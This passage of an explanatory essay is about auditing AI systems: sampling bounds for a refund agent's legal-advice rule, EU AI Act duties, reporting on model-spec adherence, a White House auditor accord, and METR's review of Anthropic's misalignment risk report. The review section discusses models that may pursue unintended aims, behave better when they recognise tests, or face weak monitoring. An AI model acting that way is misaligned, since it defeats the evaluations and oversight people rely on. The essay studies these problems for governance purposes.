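- R4 (legal advice): Two lawyers read 600 conversations, drawn at random from those that a filter had marked as law-related. Both lawyers found a violation in 3 of them, and at least one lawyer did in 9. With 95% confidence, the violation rate in such conversations was at most 1.3% by the stricter count and 2.6% by the looser one. This finding ends with a new model version, prompt, tool, filter or rubric, a confirmed tracker alarm or a new kind of customer message, and on 1 February 2027 at the latest.

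The R2 and R3 findings can still hold after a change of model, but they cover less than they may appear to. The auditor hasn't checked whether staff read the 119 cases before approving them, and somebody who knows Ben's date of birth could pass as Ben.

For R4, the auditor should report results separately for law-related conversations and those the filter rejected, and give no overall rate. Law-related conversations make up 1% of the total, so the upper limit of 2.6% on their violation rate would become 0.026% overall, or about five violations a week, if the filter missed nothing. Suppose the lawyers also read 300 conversations that the filter had rejected and found no violation. By the 3/n rule, the rate among rejected conversations could still be as high as 1%. The filter rejects 19,800 conversations a week, so there could be almost 200 further violations among them.

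### What the EU AI Act requires

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that most duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places customer-service agents that process refunds under the Act's lighter transparency rules and under data-protection law. Such an agent becomes high-risk if it is part of decisions about credit or insurance, which could happen if the shop let it decide which customers may pay in instalments. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not prevent this classification if the shop's own materials showed that such a use was feasible and foreseeable.

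For high-risk systems, *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) lists duties including risk management throughout the system's life, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. Providers must also monitor their systems after release. The gate's records would help with logging, and a bounded rate is suitable for documenting accuracy. The Act doesn't specify a number for "appropriate", so the provider has to choose a limit and defend it.

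*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives August 2026, the date in the original Act, as the start of these duties. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. A compliance statement should therefore specify which version of the Act the auditor applied.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently comply if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. They base this conclusion on several duties. The published accuracy may describe an earlier version of the agent, and the people overseeing it may not know how it now behaves. Even if monitoring reveals a problem, the provider can't connect it to a cause. The provider also can't tell whether the agent is adapting as expected or has undergone a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment.

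The argument depends on what counts as untraceable. Trackers and behavioural-shift tests would detect many, but not all, changes in a rented model, and it isn't clear whether a regulator would accept that. The technical standards that should settle such questions were mostly confidential drafts in early 2026. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They also discuss enforcing limits on an agent's privileges outside the model, as the refund gate does.

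### Reporting adherence to published rules

Signatories to the AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models commit to describing how their models should behave, according to *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the duty to report whether models follow this description probably covers only behaviour related to the systemic risks a provider has identified, such as harmful manipulation.

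Chan, who works at GovAI, proposes that developers report on every behaviour in their specifications. The system card would give test results for each one or explain why there are none, much as a server scanner returns "notchecked" instead of leaving out a rule. The system card for GPT-5.3 Codex discusses data destruction but doesn't clearly evaluate whether the model pauses for approval when it should. Under the proposal, developers would also publish results from real use and describe serious violations, how they investigated them and what they changed.

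They would also describe their internal processes. For example, hardware attestation that the live system prompt matches the published one would let outsiders perform a check like R1.

Chan doubts that the resulting scores would be easy to interpret. The difference between 95% and 98% adherence may mean nothing, and two companies' tests of the same behaviour may not be comparable. OpenAI calls its own published results a "low-resolution view" of adherence.

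Pressure to show high scores could also make the specifications worse. Developers might leave out behaviours that are hard to achieve, or describe them so vaguely that almost any answer complies. For example, the shop could change R4 to "the agent gives no inappropriate legal advice". Its lawyers would probably find fewer violations in the same 600 conversations, and the score would rise although no customer had received a better answer. Publishing the old and new wording next to the scores would make such changes easier to notice.

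Chan suggests that companies that build on other developers' models could also publish specifications. General developers are unlikely to write rules for particular situations, such as certain legal questions. R1 to R4 are a small specification of this kind.

### The auditors that six companies agreed to hire

In the United States, outside audits of the largest developers currently rest on a voluntary agreement. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In December, they agreed to dates:

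| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors have no set date to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

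Because of the order of the deadlines, an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to compare the company with. The standards are also internal, unlike the usual server baseline, which comes from an outside body, so each company may write the rules and choose who checks them.

The planned controls need more precise wording too. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor can't test for "unexpected" access until somebody lists the systems a model is expected to access. A gate could then refuse every other connection, and the auditor could report on the gate in the same form as for R2.

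### METR's review of a claim about behaviour

Anthropic has already let outsiders review a much broader claim than R4. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The argument consists of eight claims and a list of limitations.

One claim in Anthropic's report is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and Anthropic's alignment tests. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. For example, if models recognise tests and behave better in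 them, the results from both the earlier and the current models could be misleading. Anthropic lists this problem, unnoticed evaluation awareness, among the report's limitations.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

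They could not establish that the models were aligned, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of "low risk" is weaker evidence if the methods often miss high risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a reader initially believes there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and an assessment finds "low risk" in 95% of cases where the risk is low. If it also finds "low risk" in 80% of cases where the risk is high, this finding lowers the reader's estimate only to 8.6%. If it makes that mistake in 20% of high-risk cases, the estimate falls to 2.3%.

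METR acknowledges that the review has a narrow basis. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their text, but it made no redactions, and they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had more access for a later review of whether AI could dangerously speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of this evidence, though METR lists what it could and couldn't discuss.

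That makes METR's independence important. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and that an accountant with similar social ties would count as conflicted. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, but it has still criticised Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim of very low risk in its February 2026 report. But public criticism doesn't give METR the power to make Anthropic act on it.

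### Checklists and safety cases

Anthropic's report resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A configuration audit uses a checklist instead.

The best argument for checklists is that they leave less room for persuasion. Every company answers the same questions, a missing answer is easy to see, and two auditors should reach the same result. Checklists can also support less standardised work. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

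A checklist can cover only the problems that the people who write it know about. For server security, they can draw on decades of known attacks, yet the standards that Stevens and colleagues examined still had many gaps. Nobody has a list of tests that would show a language model to be safe.

Supporters of safety cases can argue that the developer should therefore have to explain why its evidence justifies its conclusion. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step in that reasoning. For example, a checklist would have recorded only that "catastrophic risk is low" passed, but METR's October review also explains that the risk is low mainly because the models could not do enough damage. An auditor who knows this can see that the finding may not hold for the next, more capable model, even if Anthropic's safeguards stay the same.

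A safety case can also be too vague to check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their models are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks outside investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Other companies could then try the same methods, independent scientists could help develop standards, and readers could judge whether the evaluators were competent. The redactions in METR's November assessment show how hard it is to publish the most useful evidence when it is also commercially valuable.

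The refund agent's audit needs both a checklist and a short argument. The checklist covers R1 and the settings that the gate relies on for R2 and R3. For R4, the auditor should argue that the filter finds the relevant conversations, that the lawyers apply the rubric consistently, and that future customers will write much as customers did in October. A reviewer who doubts one of these steps can test it without repeating the whole audit. The filter is the obvious one to test first, because the only evidence for it is 300 conversations.
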